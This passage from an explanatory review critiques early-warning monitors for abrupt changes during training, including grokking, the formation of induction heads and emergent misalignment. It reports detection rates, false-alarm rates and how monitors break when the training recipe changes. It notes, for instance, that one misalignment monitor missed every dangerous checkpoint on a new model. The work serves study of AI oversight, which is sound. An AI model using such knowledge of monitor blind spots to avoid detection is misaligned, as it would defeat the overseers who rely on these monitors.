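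The SCAN formula also gives impossible lead times within the range of the data. When t exceeds about 39,000 steps, the lead is longer than t. For the slowest run, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm 25,000 steps before training began.

The time of the alarm also doesn't help much to predict the time of the event. At a learning rate of 0.0005, two SCAN runs both raised the alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Among the three Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.0001, the run with the earliest alarm (step 1,000) had the latest event (step 44,000), and the run with the latest alarm (step 13,500) had the earliest event (step 29,000).

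A further problem is that the scaling law for modular arithmetic was fitted only to the 43 grokking runs with a detectable alarm. Four formulas grokked at all six learning rates, and with three seeds for each combination, that makes up to 72 grokking runs. The rule may therefore have raised no alarm in as many as 29 of them, probably mostly at high learning rates, where memorisation and generalisation overlap.

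### A warning of 12,000 steps

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, track how evenly a network's activations vary across their possible directions. They take the activations just before the output layer for 512 training examples and calculate the share of the total variance, p, along each of d independent directions. The score is

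H = −Σ p·ln(p) / ln(d)

H is 1 if the variance is equal in all directions and 0 if all of it lies in one direction. If four directions hold 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the variance, H is about 0.68. In ten runs on modular addition, H fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 at grokking, which came at step 14,360 on average.

The study gives two very different lead times. A simple alarm rule, a drop of more than 0.05 over five checks, came before grokking in all ten runs, with a mean lead of 1,020 steps. The much longer warning of about 12,000 steps comes from a formula that forecasts the remaining time:

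remaining steps = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

Truong and colleagues date this warning from the first check at which the forecast is within 20% of the true grokking step. That date is known only after the network has grokked. During training, the operator sees a series of forecasts and cannot tell which is the first accurate one.

An early forecast can also be accurate without containing any information about the particular run. At the starting entropy of 0.78, the formula gives about 13,300 remaining steps, which is close to the average grokking time in the runs used to fit it. In five further runs with the same settings, the networks grokked at steps 9,200, 11,300, 12,000, 12,300 and 26,500. A constant forecast of step 12,000 would have been within 20% in three of these runs from the first step, which would count as a warning 11,300 to 12,300 steps ahead.

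The study's main accuracy figure has a similar weakness. Its forecasts are off by 3% to 4% on average, but the study measures that error at the step just before grokking, when forecasting "now" would have almost no error.

Truong and colleagues also propose an entropy of 0.609 as a critical threshold and state that every run crossed it before generalising. This is hard to reconcile with their other results, because 0.609 is the average entropy when runs generalised. One run still had an entropy of 0.654 when it generalised, and since entropy fell steadily, it should have reached 0.609 only afterwards.

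Only three runs did not grok, and one of them crossed the threshold. That run trained a simpler type of network, without attention, on a smaller version of the task. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far past the threshold, and it had not grokked after 80,000 steps. The other two runs, transformers in a separate experiment, never crossed the threshold, but the researchers were deliberately keeping their entropy high. These three runs are too few and too different to give a false-alarm rate for ordinary training. The drop rule also missed half of the grokking events on another task, combining permutations of five objects, where grokking came much sooner.

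### A warning at step 100

*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) fits ten bell-shaped clusters to a network's activations during training. The precision β measures how narrow the clusters are. In theory, all ten can stably share one centre while β is below a critical value of 1/λ, where λ is the variance of the activations along their most variable direction. The clusters tend to separate above this threshold, which Yang interprets as the point where the network's representation can first split into distinct concepts.

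On modular addition, β passed its critical value at about step 37, and the network grokked at about step 8,900. Yang describes the ratio of β to its critical value at step 100 as a signal some 8,400 steps ahead of any movement in test accuracy. But the ratio passed 1 between steps 34 and 60 in all 15 runs of the experiment, including the three without weight decay, which had not grokked when training ended at step 50,000. Because the crossing comes so early, the lead time is nearly the same as the grokking time. With weight decay at 0.1, networks took about 147,000 steps to grok, so the same crossing would count as a warning of about 147,000 steps.

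The three runs without weight decay may not be true negatives, since runs with weight decay at 0.1 or 0.2 would also have looked negative at step 50,000. Even so, an operator cannot use a signal that appears at nearly the same step in every run to distinguish runs that will grok soon, late or never. In this experiment, most of that information came from weight decay, which the operator chooses before training begins. The time to grok was roughly proportional to weight decay to the power −1.23. Yang does combine the signal with weight decay in the forecast, and describes a network past the crossing only as "eligible to grok".

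### Evidence about causes

Researchers who study grokking can reply that they want to explain it, and that this does not require an alarm with a known error rate. They can test whether a process causes grokking by interfering with the process in runs where grokking happens and seeing what changes. All three groups of signals above have some support from theory or from such experiments.

Xu found the about 16 directions along which a network's attention weights had mainly moved in an earlier run, then weakened the part of each gradient that pointed elsewhere. Removing three-quarters of that part delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps. Removing all of it prevented grokking in all 12 runs. When 16 random directions replaced the learned ones, partial removal had almost no effect, though full removal still prevented grokking. Truong and colleagues kept the entropy high by mixing 10% of another example's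 activations into each example, which delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps on average. The delay was about 8,300 steps when they also made the size of the weights change as it normally would.

Other interventions give less support to the idea that the commutator defect causes grokking. On modular arithmetic, all 27 runs grokked at about the usual time even when the weights were pushed along the direction in which the two orders of steps differ. On Dyck, a similar push roughly halved the time to grok. On SCAN, a strong push prevented grokking, while mild noise brought it forward to about step 8,500. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* calls this 32% faster than the fastest unmodified run, but that run grokked at about step 9,500, so the gain is about 11%.

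The reply is sound for claims about causes, but it does not show that a cause can serve as a warning, because something necessary for an event can also be present in every run where the event never happens. Fitting the training data is an example. In Power and colleagues' division run, an alarm triggered by nearly perfect training accuracy would have had a warning window of 99.9%, but it would also have gone off in every run that memorised its training data and never generalised.

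If a signal is necessary for grokking, a run without it will not grok. An operator could use the signal's absence to rule out grokking, but only if the detection rate is close to 100%. The defect alarm missed at least one SCAN event and perhaps many in modular arithmetic.

A theoretical derivation has the same limit as an intervention. Hennick and Corlouer's warning for training, which they base on critical slowing down, may correctly describe what happens before one kind of transition. But negative runs, in which no transition occurs, are needed to measure how often the same signal rises for other reasons.

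The reply also stops applying once a paper recommends its signal for use. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* proposes that operators compute the defect every 100 to 500 steps and expect generalisation after a sustained spike. Only a count that includes negative runs can support this claim about what follows an alarm.

### Reports that join the two quantities

Work on other systems shows that it is practical to report how far ahead a method looks together with its detection and false-alarm rates. A study of r/place, Reddit's experiment in which users coloured a shared canvas pixel by pixel, reports that its warnings caught half of the transitions due within 20 minutes, at a false-positive rate of 3.7%.

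BATON, a driving benchmark, measures recall (the detection rate) at a fixed number of false alarms per hour and with a minimum lead time. Because these two limits are the same for every method, recall can be compared between methods. An alarm that is always on would exceed the permitted number of false alarms, and one that detects an event only as it happens would miss the minimum lead time.

An August 2026 study of early training telemetry (the measurements a run logs during training) fixes the decision time in advance and measures the errors made at that time. If the decision is at step 500, for instance, a method cannot gain lead time by raising its alarm earlier, so methods are compared by their error rates.

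For a warning of abrupt change in training, an adequate report contains:

- the event criterion and the alarm rule, both fixed before the test, with an alarm rule that uses only data available when the alarm goes off
- the number of runs with the event, and how many of them had an alarm before it, after it or not at all
- the number of negative runs, why they count as negative, how long they trained and how many raised an alarm under the same rule
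- the lead time of every run with an alarm, including negative values for late ones
- the spacing of the checks and the unit of the false-alarm rate, such as runs, checkpoints or hours
- the detection rate, false-alarm rate and lead time together at several thresholds
- intervals for both rates, even if no negative run raised an alarm
- the results of a timer, and of a prediction from the training settings alone, on the same runs

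## Gaining lead time from an earlier signal

Lowering a monitor's threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. A signal that starts to rise earlier, or that more clearly separates runs with the event from runs without it, gives more warning at the same false-alarm rate. In the formula lead ≈ G − ln(γ)/I, changing the threshold changes γ, while a better signal increases the gap G or the information per check I.

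US tornado warnings improved for years, then changed as they would under a higher threshold for issuing them. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) covers 1986 to 2016. Between 1986 and 2011, the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 26% to 70%. The share of warnings that were false slowly fell, and successful warnings still came about 19 minutes ahead on average. A lower threshold would normally have produced more false warnings, so the warnings themselves had improved. In 2012, forecasters began to issue shorter warnings and apparently tried harder to avoid false ones. False warnings became less common, but over the following years the detection rate dropped to about 50% and the average lead time to under 16 minutes, as expected with a higher threshold.

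Some of the earlier rise in detection may also have come from forecasters lowering their threshold for issuing warnings. Glahn (2005) summarises an analysis by Brooks in which detection rose during the 1990s while false alarms increased slightly, which is consistent with a lower threshold.

The language-model half of Howe's paper tests whether an earlier signal can improve the trade-off in training runs. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its language models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Howe recorded the predictions and pass marks before the runs, in a public code repository rather than an independent registry.

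### Why a previous-token head has to come first

The event in these experiments is the formation of induction heads, and the precursor is a simpler component called a previous-token head. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. At the second "Mrs", the induction head has to find the position of "Dursley", the word that followed "Mrs" the first time. An attention head finds positions by comparing the contents of the current position with those of each earlier one. At first, the position of "Dursley" contains only "Dursley", which has nothing in common with "Mrs".

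A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies the preceding token into each position, so the position of "Dursley" also contains "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head can match it to that position and copy "Dursley". A standard transformer needs at least two attention layers to do this because the second step uses the output of the first, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains.

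Olsson and colleagues tested this account by building the missing information into the network. In attention, each position j offers a "key" k(j) for others to match against. They replaced it with a mixture of its own key and its neighbour's:

new key(j) = s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j−1)

The network learns the mixing weight s, which lies between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using context, an improvement they never showed without it, and deeper models improved earlier in training.

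In a standard transformer, the previous-token head is necessary for an induction head but not sufficient. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the induction mechanism into three parts: copying the previous token, matching it with the current one, and copying the answer to the output. The researchers trained small networks with some parts fixed in their finished form from the start. When they fixed only one head's attention to the previous token, the loss still fell abruptly, much as it did without the fix. When they also supplied the copied information, the fall took about 75,000 training iterations instead of 200,000.

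They explain the abruptness with a toy model in which the output is a product of three parts. In the simplest version, each part is a single number, and the network has to make a · b · c equal to 1, with a loss of ½(1 − abc)². Training increases a at a rate of bc(1 − abc). If all three numbers are 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. Changing c to 1 raises it to about 0.1, and changing both b and c to 1 raises it to 0.9. Each part therefore learns slowly until the others work, and then they all finish quickly.

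The gap between precursor and event therefore depends on how hard the remaining parts are to learn. In the same experiments, having more kinds of item slowed the matching, and having more possible labels slowed the copying of the answer.

A trained induction mechanism needs the previous-token head to act first, but the weights can start to change in a different order during training. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) proves for a simplified network that one training step can align the second layer before another step teaches the first layer to look one position back. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) also analyses learning from the top layer down. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a previous-token score rises early enough to be a useful warning.

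### Thirty runs with identical settings

Howe trained the networks on an artificial language in which the next token depends on the current one and earlier stretches of text reappear at varying distances. The varying distance matters because, in the first design, a network could copy from a fixed number of positions back without forming an induction head.

The main experiment had 45 runs:

- 30 two-layer transformers with the same settings and different seeds, all of which had the event
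- 10 negative runs on the same language without repetition, so that the networks had no reason to learn to copy
- 5 negative runs with a single layer, in which induction heads cannot form

The event, a copy advantage of at least 2 nats, came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The monitor tracked the strength of attention to the previous token in the first layer and raised an alarm when that strength reached 0.10.

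Howe compared this alarm with one based on the training loss. To give the loss-based alarm an advantage over the precursor, Howe tried many loss thresholds on the finished runs and kept the best one, which an operator could not do during training.

| | Precursor | Best-case loss threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Previous-token score of at least 0.10 | Loss down to 2.077 |
| Rank correlation with event times | 0.977 | 0.977 |
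| Median lead | 975 steps | 50 steps |
| Shortest lead | 825 steps | −25 steps |
| False alarms in 15 negative runs | 0 | Not reported |

The rank correlation is 1 if the runs with earlier alarms always have earlier events. The two signals are equally good by this measure, although the precursor gives almost 20 times as much warning. The published leads are all consistent with checks every 25 steps, so the loss alarm typically came about two checks before the event.

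A rule that detects the event only as it happens can still score well if it is judged on ranking skill alone. Suppose three runs have their events at steps 5,700, 6,400 and 7,200, and a rule raises its alarm 100 steps after each one, at steps 5,800, 6,500 and 7,300. Adding the same delay to every alarm doesn't change their order, so the rank correlation is 1 even though every lead is −100 steps.

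Detection rates can mislead in the same way. Before October 2007, the National Weather Service counted a tornado as detected even if the warning came after it had formed. Brooks and Correia imagine a system that recognises every tornado, but only once it is on the ground. Under that definition, its detection rate would have been 100%. Howe had planned to compare the two signals by rank correlation alone and reports that the precursor did not do better on that measure.

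A threshold sweep would strengthen the comparison, but Howe does not report lead times or false alarms at other loss thresholds. A falling loss reaches a higher threshold sooner, so some other loss threshold would have given more than 50 steps of warning. An alarm at that threshold would probably also have gone off in negative runs, because their loss falls too as they learn which tokens usually follow which. The precursor's threshold could also have been lower. In the ten runs without repetition, the score never rose above 0.061, so an alarm at 0.07 would have come at least as early without a false alarm in those runs.

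For comparison, a timer set to step 5,000 would have gone off 650 to 2,400 steps before the event in all 30 runs, often earlier than the precursor. But it would have narrowed the event's timing only to a range of 1,750 steps. The precursor's leads all fell between 825 and 1,125 steps, a range of 300.

This also shows that the precursor adds information to a prediction from the training settings. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) examines how the formation of induction heads depends on the batch size (the number of text sequences per update) and the length of text the model sees at once. A prediction from such settings is the same for all 30 of Howe's runs, so it can't be used to tell which will change first.

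Early behaviour did not help predict when the abrupt change would happen either. The networks' copying improved slightly beforehand, but the timing of this improvement had a correlation of only −0.03 with the timing of the change.

### A language built as a trap

Howe had expected the precursor, the previous-token head, to form even in the runs without repetition and cause false alarms there. It did not form, because the current token alone was enough to predict the next one in that language. These negative runs were therefore an easy test for the monitor.

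Howe therefore designed a language in which the precursor has another use, because the likely next token depends partly on the token before the current one. In an invented example, "c" might usually follow "a b", while "e" usually follows "d b". A network then benefits from looking one position back even if no text ever repeats. Two earlier attempts at such a language failed. One was too hard to learn, so the previous-token head had no use, and the other gave the network so much else to learn that induction heads did not form within the training budget.

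In the working version, the precursor alone raised a false alarm in all ten runs where Howe blocked the event. The score reached its threshold between steps 650 and 4,400.

The solution was to require both the previous-token score and a modest improvement in copying at the same check. Howe had set this combined rule before the runs. It raised no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs with the event, its alarms came in the same order as the events, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The copying signal was not reliable alone, since Howe reports that it raised brief false alarms in two of the runs with the event.

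| Rule | Ordinary language: median lead | Ordinary language: false alarms | Trap language: median lead | Trap language: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor alone | 975 steps | 0 of 15 | Not reported | 10 of 10 |
| Precursor and behaviour together | Not reported | 0 of 15 | 1,900 steps | 0 of 10 |

On any one run, the combined rule can't go off before the precursor alone does, because it needs both the precursor's threshold and a second one to be crossed. The table therefore doesn't show that the combined rule gives almost twice as much warning. The 1,900 steps come from a different language, and Howe's alarms tend to come at a similar fraction of the way to the event, so a language that takes longer to learn gives a longer lead in steps. A fair comparison needs both rules' lead times on the same runs, which Howe does not report for either language.

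The combined rule improves the trade-off in the trap language, at least compared with an alarm that goes off everywhere. A higher threshold on the previous-token score might have removed some false alarms, but the network also builds this component in blocked runs, and the behavioural signal adds information that the score lacks.

### Prediction intervals and two blind tests

Because the precursor's leads varied so little, Howe could turn each alarm into a forecast of when the event would come. The method, split-conformal prediction, sets the width of an interval from past errors:

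1. Take 15 of the 30 runs and forecast each event as the alarm step plus 975.
2. Measure how far each forecast is from the actual event.
3. Choose a margin large enough to cover the required share of these errors, in this case 90%.
4. Apply that margin to the other 15 runs and count how many events fall inside.

With only 15 errors, the standard version of the method uses the largest one as the margin. If the runs are interchangeable, a new run's error has at least a 15/16 (about 94%) chance of falling within that margin. Howe's intervals were typically 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 held-out runs. A method with 90% true coverage would succeed in all 15 about 21% of the time, so the result is consistent with the target, but also with somewhat higher or lower coverage.

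The same method works with the loss alarm, but the forecast then arrives only about 50 steps before the event, which may be too late to act on even if the interval is narrow.

Howe then finalized the whole rule, including its prediction that the event would occur 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it once on new runs with each of two new configurations.

| | Wider network, less repetition | New table of token probabilities |
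|---|---|---|
| Runs with the event | 10 | 10 |
| Alarm before the event | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Event inside the interval | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Median lead | 1,012 steps | 987.5 steps |
| False alarms | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

These are the strongest results in the paper, because Howe could no longer adjust the rule to fit the runs. The pass mark for the first test, 7 of 10, was low, since an interval with a true coverage of 60% would pass 38% of the time. Such an interval would cover all ten events only 0.6% of the time. The exact 95% intervals for the coverage are 69% to 100% in the first test and 55% to 99.7% in the second.

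The configurations were also fairly similar to the original. The second test used what Howe calls an "entirely different language", generated by the same program with a new random seed, so the probabilities changed while the structure stayed the same. The event also took about as long to occur as before. Howe later found that changing the learning rate or batch size can change the gap by a factor of more than two, so the fixed interval would not have held under those changes.

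### What "certified" can mean

Howe calls the false-alarm rate "certified" because the correctly combined rule raised no false alarms in 33 negative runs. By the formula for zero counts, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. Each blind test had only three negative runs, which leaves a possible rate of up to 63%, so those tests provide almost no evidence about false alarms.

The 33 runs also differ from one another, and the bound applies only to future runs drawn from the same mixture. The precursor alone gave no false alarms in 15 negative runs of the ordinary language, but it gave false alarms in all ten negative runs of the trap language. Before building the trap language, Howe could have used the first 15 runs to report an upper bound of 18% on the false-alarm rate, and the next ten runs would all have produced false alarms. A new kind of language could expose a similar weakness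 in the combined rule.

The paper's two headline numbers also come from different rules. The median lead of 975 steps is for the precursor alone, the count of zero in 33 is for the combined rule, and neither rule achieved both.

Finally, the negative runs in the main experiment had either no repetition in the data or only one layer, so an operator could have predicted their outcome without a monitor. All 30 runs with the standard settings had the event. The experiment therefore can't measure how often the alarm would go off in a run that meets the conditions for the event but never has it. Weight decay caused a similar problem in the grokking studies.

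### The same order in public models

Howe also examined published models from other groups. In five sets of Pythia checkpoints, with 70 to 410 million parameters, the precursor again rose first. After about 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score was 0.37, roughly ten times its starting level, while the induction score was 0.019. At the next checkpoint, the induction score was 0.93. The precursor gave an earlier alarm than the best-case loss threshold in four of the five sets.

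Howe then applied fixed thresholds to two generations of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In the first generation, the precursor had formed by 8 billion tokens, and the copy advantage first passed 2 nats at the 12-billion checkpoint. In the second, the precursor was present at 1 billion tokens, when the model could not yet copy, and the ability appeared by the 21-billion checkpoint. The precursor came first in all seven sets, but the checkpoints are too far apart to give exact lead times. The event occurred in every set, so these results cannot provide a false-alarm rate.

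The order depends on what researchers count as the precursor. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) recorded when three models, each with about a billion active parameters, first had at least 30 previous-token heads. One OLMo model reached that number at 117 billion tokens, long after three induction heads had formed at 23 billion. The other two models each reached both milestones at a single checkpoint. Howe instead uses the highest score of any single head in the early layers. The mechanism supports Howe's choice, since *What needs to go right for an induction head?* found that one previous-token head can be enough to make an induction head partly work.

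Xu also tracked a signal that requires less knowledge of the mechanism: the number of directions a head's outputs spread over. In Pythia's strongest induction head, this number rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. The head first passed Xu's test for induction at the 6.3 billion token checkpoint, but Xu sampled no checkpoints between 1.07 and 6.3 billion. All ten heads Xu followed showed the same pattern, but Xu chose them because they were induction heads at the end of training. Several heads that do other jobs ranked above the induction heads on this measure, so the early signal is a poor guide to which ability will emerge.

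Researchers can't easily use public models to test forecasts for individual runs. Howe's five Pythia sets share their batch size and text length, and all changed between the same two checkpoints, so a constant forecast of 2.1 billion tokens would have been right every time. To show that a monitor provides information beyond the settings, researchers need several runs with identical settings and slightly different event times to check whether later alarms go with later events.

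van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, published part of what this requires: ten runs with different seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. But the checkpoints jump from step 512 to step 1,000 and then to 2,000, just when induction heads form. In Howe's own 30 runs, the latest event came only 1.31 times as late as the earliest. With a similar spread, all ten Pythia seeds would appear to change at the same one or two checkpoints, too few dates to rank them.

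Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten GPT-2 runs from 2021 with 600 checkpoints per run, which might allow a finer test. That test would still need matching runs in which the event cannot happen.

### Abilities without a known precursor

The main limit is that most abilities have no known precursor. Before anyone used one component of induction to forecast another, researchers had worked out how induction heads function in small models and why the previous-token head had to work first. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model learns to deceive or to carry out a cyberattack. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that even the induction mechanism becomes more complex in larger models.

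Searching for a signal without such an account is risky. In Howe's grokking runs, one such signal seemed to give a very long warning, but it failed a confirmation test because it mostly responded to the changes Howe had made to the training. The directions that Nghiem and colleagues monitor for emergent misalignment are plausibly connected to the behaviour, but most of their alarms came at the same checkpoint as the event.

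Howe suggests that a laboratory start from a known precursor and train models in which the ability cannot form, including some in which the precursor is useful for another reason. Howe thinks these blocked runs are possible in principle at any scale. They are practical for copying, because researchers can remove repeated text from the data or use a single layer. For a broad ability such as deception, it is much less clear which data to remove, or whether a model trained without them would be similar enough to the original to give a meaningful false-alarm rate.

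## When the training recipe changes

A training recipe is the set of choices behind a run, such as the model, the data, the learning rate and the batch size. Researchers set a monitor's threshold using runs from one recipe, but an operator will often want to use the monitor with another. Under the new recipe, the monitor's score may still rank dangerous runs above safe ones, but the old threshold may be too high or too low. Even when an alarm is correct, the lead time may be much shorter or longer than it was under the old recipe.

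In this invented example, a researcher has set a threshold of 6 under the old recipe. The table gives the highest scores that runs reach. For runs with an event, it counts only scores before the event.

| What the new recipe does | Runs without the event | Runs with the event | Result with a threshold of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 3 | 8 to 11 | No errors |
| Adds 5 to every score | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 | A false alarm in every negative run |
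| Halves every score | 0.5 to 1.5 | 4 to 5.5 | Every event missed |
| Makes training half as fast | 1 to 3 | 8 to 11 | Correct alarms, but twice the lead time |

The AUROC is 1 in all four rows because it depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show that the threshold has stopped working. False alarms at least show the operator that something is wrong, but a monitor that misses every event raises no alarms, as it would if every run were safe.

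Setting the threshold as a multiple of each run's own baseline corrects for a new recipe that rescales every score, but not for one that adds a constant. If the baseline is 2 and dangerous runs reach 10, the ratio is 5, and it stays 5 when all scores halve. If the new recipe instead adds 5 to every score, the ratio drops to 15/7, or about 2.1. The grokking rule of Wang and colleagues uses a baseline this way but still missed every event on a second set of seeds.

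### The misalignment monitor on other models

Nghiem and colleagues tested their misalignment monitor outside the conditions in which they had calibrated it. The monitor predicts the share of misaligned answers from drift along seven directions. They had fine-tuned the original models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. The table gives results for the random-forest version of the monitor, with the alarm line at 6% throughout.

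| Change | AUROC | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.989 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Reworded instructions for finding the seven directions | 0.984 | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 0.931 | 21.7% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, without refitting | 0.832 | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, after refitting | 0.930 | 16.4% | 0% |
| Phi-4 14B, without refitting | 0.992 | 0% | 7.4% |

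Rewording the instructions left the ranking almost unchanged but made misses nearly five times as common, even though the fine-tuned models were the same. In most rows the errors are misses, because the regressor's predictions were too low. On the larger Qwen model, none of the 55 dangerous checkpoints triggered an alarm, a failure that can't be seen from the false-alarm rate alone, which was zero.

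A lower alarm line would have caught some of the dangerous checkpoints that the monitor missed. With the line at 3.5%, the monitor would have missed 8.9% of dangerous checkpoints under full fine-tuning and 38.2% on the larger Qwen model. Nghiem and colleagues chose these lines using the correct labels, so these are the best results possible from moving the line within their limits on false flags. For Qwen, refitting the regressor helped more than moving the line because it also improved the ranking.

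Of the three regressors, the linear one had been the least accurate on the original models, but without refitting it missed only 34.5% of dangerous checkpoints on the larger Qwen model. Accuracy under the original recipe was therefore a poor guide to which regressor would transfer.

The drift also built up faster with full fine-tuning. It levelled off within 10 steps, the interval between checks, whereas with LoRA it built up over about 60, so under full fine-tuning the size of the drift is a poor guide to how far the misalignment has progressed. There was also less time for a warning, since only 86 of the 468 checkpoints were still safe, compared with 251 under LoRA.

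Some runs also changed from safe to dangerous. Number sequences had been harmless under LoRA, but full fine-tuning on them produced dangerous Llama checkpoints, 23 of which the monitor missed. Every version of the monitor missed the same number, so these 23 were probably all the dangerous Llama checkpoints from this data.

Long harmless runs caused false alarms. In fine-tuning runs of 626 steps on ordinary instructions, the activations kept drifting although the models stayed safe. An alarm based only on drift along the main direction flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Adding the step number and the drift per step, and calibrating on another long harmless run, eliminated false alarms for three of the four models and left a false-alarm rate of 2.8% for Gemma. The new alarm also caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice.

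That alarm depends on a probability threshold of 50%. At 40%, it would have flagged 25% of Qwen's harmless checkpoints, and at 60% it would have missed 26% of Llama's dangerous ones. A small shift in the predicted probabilities under another recipe could therefore bring back either error.

### Weight norm as a clock

The weight norm seems to predict the timing of grokking well until someone changes the training recipe. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on modular addition. The norm rose while the network memorised the training problems, then fell slowly under weight decay. With weight decay at 3, the networks grokked at a norm of about 49 across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time they took to grok varied by a factor of seven.

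The norm at grokking depends on weight decay. It was about 49 at weight decay 3, 55 at 1, and 63 at 0.3. Suppose an operator calibrates an alarm at weight decay 1 to go off when the norm falls to 58. At weight decay 0.3, the network groks before the norm gets that low, so the alarm comes too late. At weight decay 3, the norm still has to fall by about 9 after the alarm, compared with about 3 at weight decay 1.

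Truong and colleagues then held the norm at a fixed value by rescaling the weights after every step. The networks grokked at whatever value they chose, but higher values made it take longer:

time to grok ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

Here ρ is the norm divided by its usual value at grokking. Holding the norm 10% above that value roughly doubles the time to grokking, since e^0.75 is about 2.1. An alarm set to go off when the norm falls to its usual value would miss the event, because the norm never falls in such a run. If the norm is held below that value, the same alarm goes off as soon as the clamp is applied and gives no information about when grokking will happen.

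Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, also broke the link between the norm and grokking, by adding a second loss that pulled together the network's internal representations of problems with the same answer. This raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, yet 22 of 30 runs still grokked within the training budget. When Howe forced ordinary training to follow the same norm, step by step, none of those 15 runs grokked. Runs with the same norm curve can therefore differ in whether they grok.

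The relationship between norm and timing also depends on the loss. In Howe (2026), *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, raising a clamped norm by 10 above its best value slowed ordinary training by a factor of at least 31, but slowed training with the second loss by a factor of 1.22. The difference is very large, although each estimate rests on three runs per clamped value.

Even without such interventions, the norm does not always change before the event. In the grokking runs in *ILDR* (2026), the norm signal came about 450 steps after the event on average.

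### Why the features that suppress false alarms break

Howe used this knowledge to test forecasters on 466 grokking runs, which involved either modular arithmetic or handwritten digit recognition. The interventions in these runs changed the time to grokking by a factor of up to about 100. Each forecaster could raise only one alarm per run, and Howe chose its settings on training runs to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

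The best forecaster under ordinary conditions combined several features, including the weight norm. On Howe's held-out seeds, its median lead was 10,400 steps, or 60% of the time between memorising and generalising. In a later test with new runs and predictions recorded in advance, the median lead was 18,000 steps. The new runs included one clamped norm value that was new to the forecaster, so it could work under some change.

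Howe then fitted the forecasters only on ordinary runs and tested them on runs with interventions. The median lead of the weight norm alone fell to zero, and the combined forecaster's performance also collapsed. A simpler probe that measured only the structure forming inside the network kept a median lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was prone to false alarms in data where some negative runs looked like grokking runs.

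The combined forecaster can miss grokking when an intervention raises the norm. Suppose a structure score of 0.5 is high enough for an alarm. Two ordinary runs both reach 0.6, one with a norm of 50 and one with a norm of 90, and only the first later groks. A forecaster fitted to such runs will raise an alarm only when the structure score is high and the norm is below, say, 60, which prevents a false alarm in the second run. Now suppose an intervention raises the norm to 120 in a run that will grok. The structure score again reaches 0.6, but the forecaster raises no alarm because the norm is above 60.

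The norm helped suppress false alarms because it differed between ordinary runs with and without the event, and that difference came from the recipe. The structure score is more closely tied to the event, so it still works after more changes to the recipe, but it also rises in runs that build the structure and never generalise. A monitor tuned to keep false alarms rare under one recipe can therefore depend on details that another recipe changes.

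Howe's remedy was to combine the structure probe with a range of norms in which earlier experiments had shown grokking was possible. Howe took the range's limits from those experiments instead of fitting them to the ordinary runs. The combined test kept a median lead of 12,400 steps, or 53% of the wait, and missed no events in the runs with interventions.

The result supports using knowledge of the mechanism, but the limits came from experiments with similar interventions, so an entirely new intervention would be a harder test. The paper also doesn't report the gate's false-alarm rate in these runs, so the gate's operating point is incomplete.

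Thresholds fitted to either task did not work on the other. On the arithmetic data, no forecaster could meet the 5% limit, because any threshold low enough to give warnings in the successful runs also gave them in too many of the stuck runs. A monitor that meets the limit on one set of runs may therefore have no acceptable threshold on another.

### A signal of the intervention itself

The longest lead time in Howe's grokking experiments, 34,200 steps, came from a spectral probe, which measures patterns in a network's internal values without using the correct answers. The probe had passed one round of validation but then failed a confirmation test whose criteria Howe had recorded in advance. It raised false alarms in new runs that could not generalise, and in individual runs it had mostly detected the intervention rather than approaching grokking.

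When an intervention starts early and makes grokking more likely, a probe that detects only the intervention can easily appear to predict grokking. Suppose ten runs with an added loss grok at step 40,000 and ten runs without it never grok. A probe that responds only to the added loss could raise an alarm at step 1,000 in the first ten runs and none in the others. It would have a lead of 39,000 steps, a detection rate of 100% and no false alarms, but its alarms would only identify which runs had the added loss, which the operator already knew.

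To expose this error, a study needs negative runs with a similar intervention. Comparing runs with and without the intervention cannot reveal it, however many runs there are. Howe's study of the second loss included 20 runs that grouped the problems at random instead of by answer. The added loss had the same form and strength, but none of these runs grokked. A probe that merely detects an added loss would raise an alarm in these runs too.

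### A gap that stretches with training

Changing the training recipe can also change the lead time without affecting the alarm's accuracy. In the language-model experiments, the first alarm came when the previous-token head formed, and induction heads formed about 975 steps later. That gap held in two blind tests because the recipe changes happened to keep the overall pace of training about the same.

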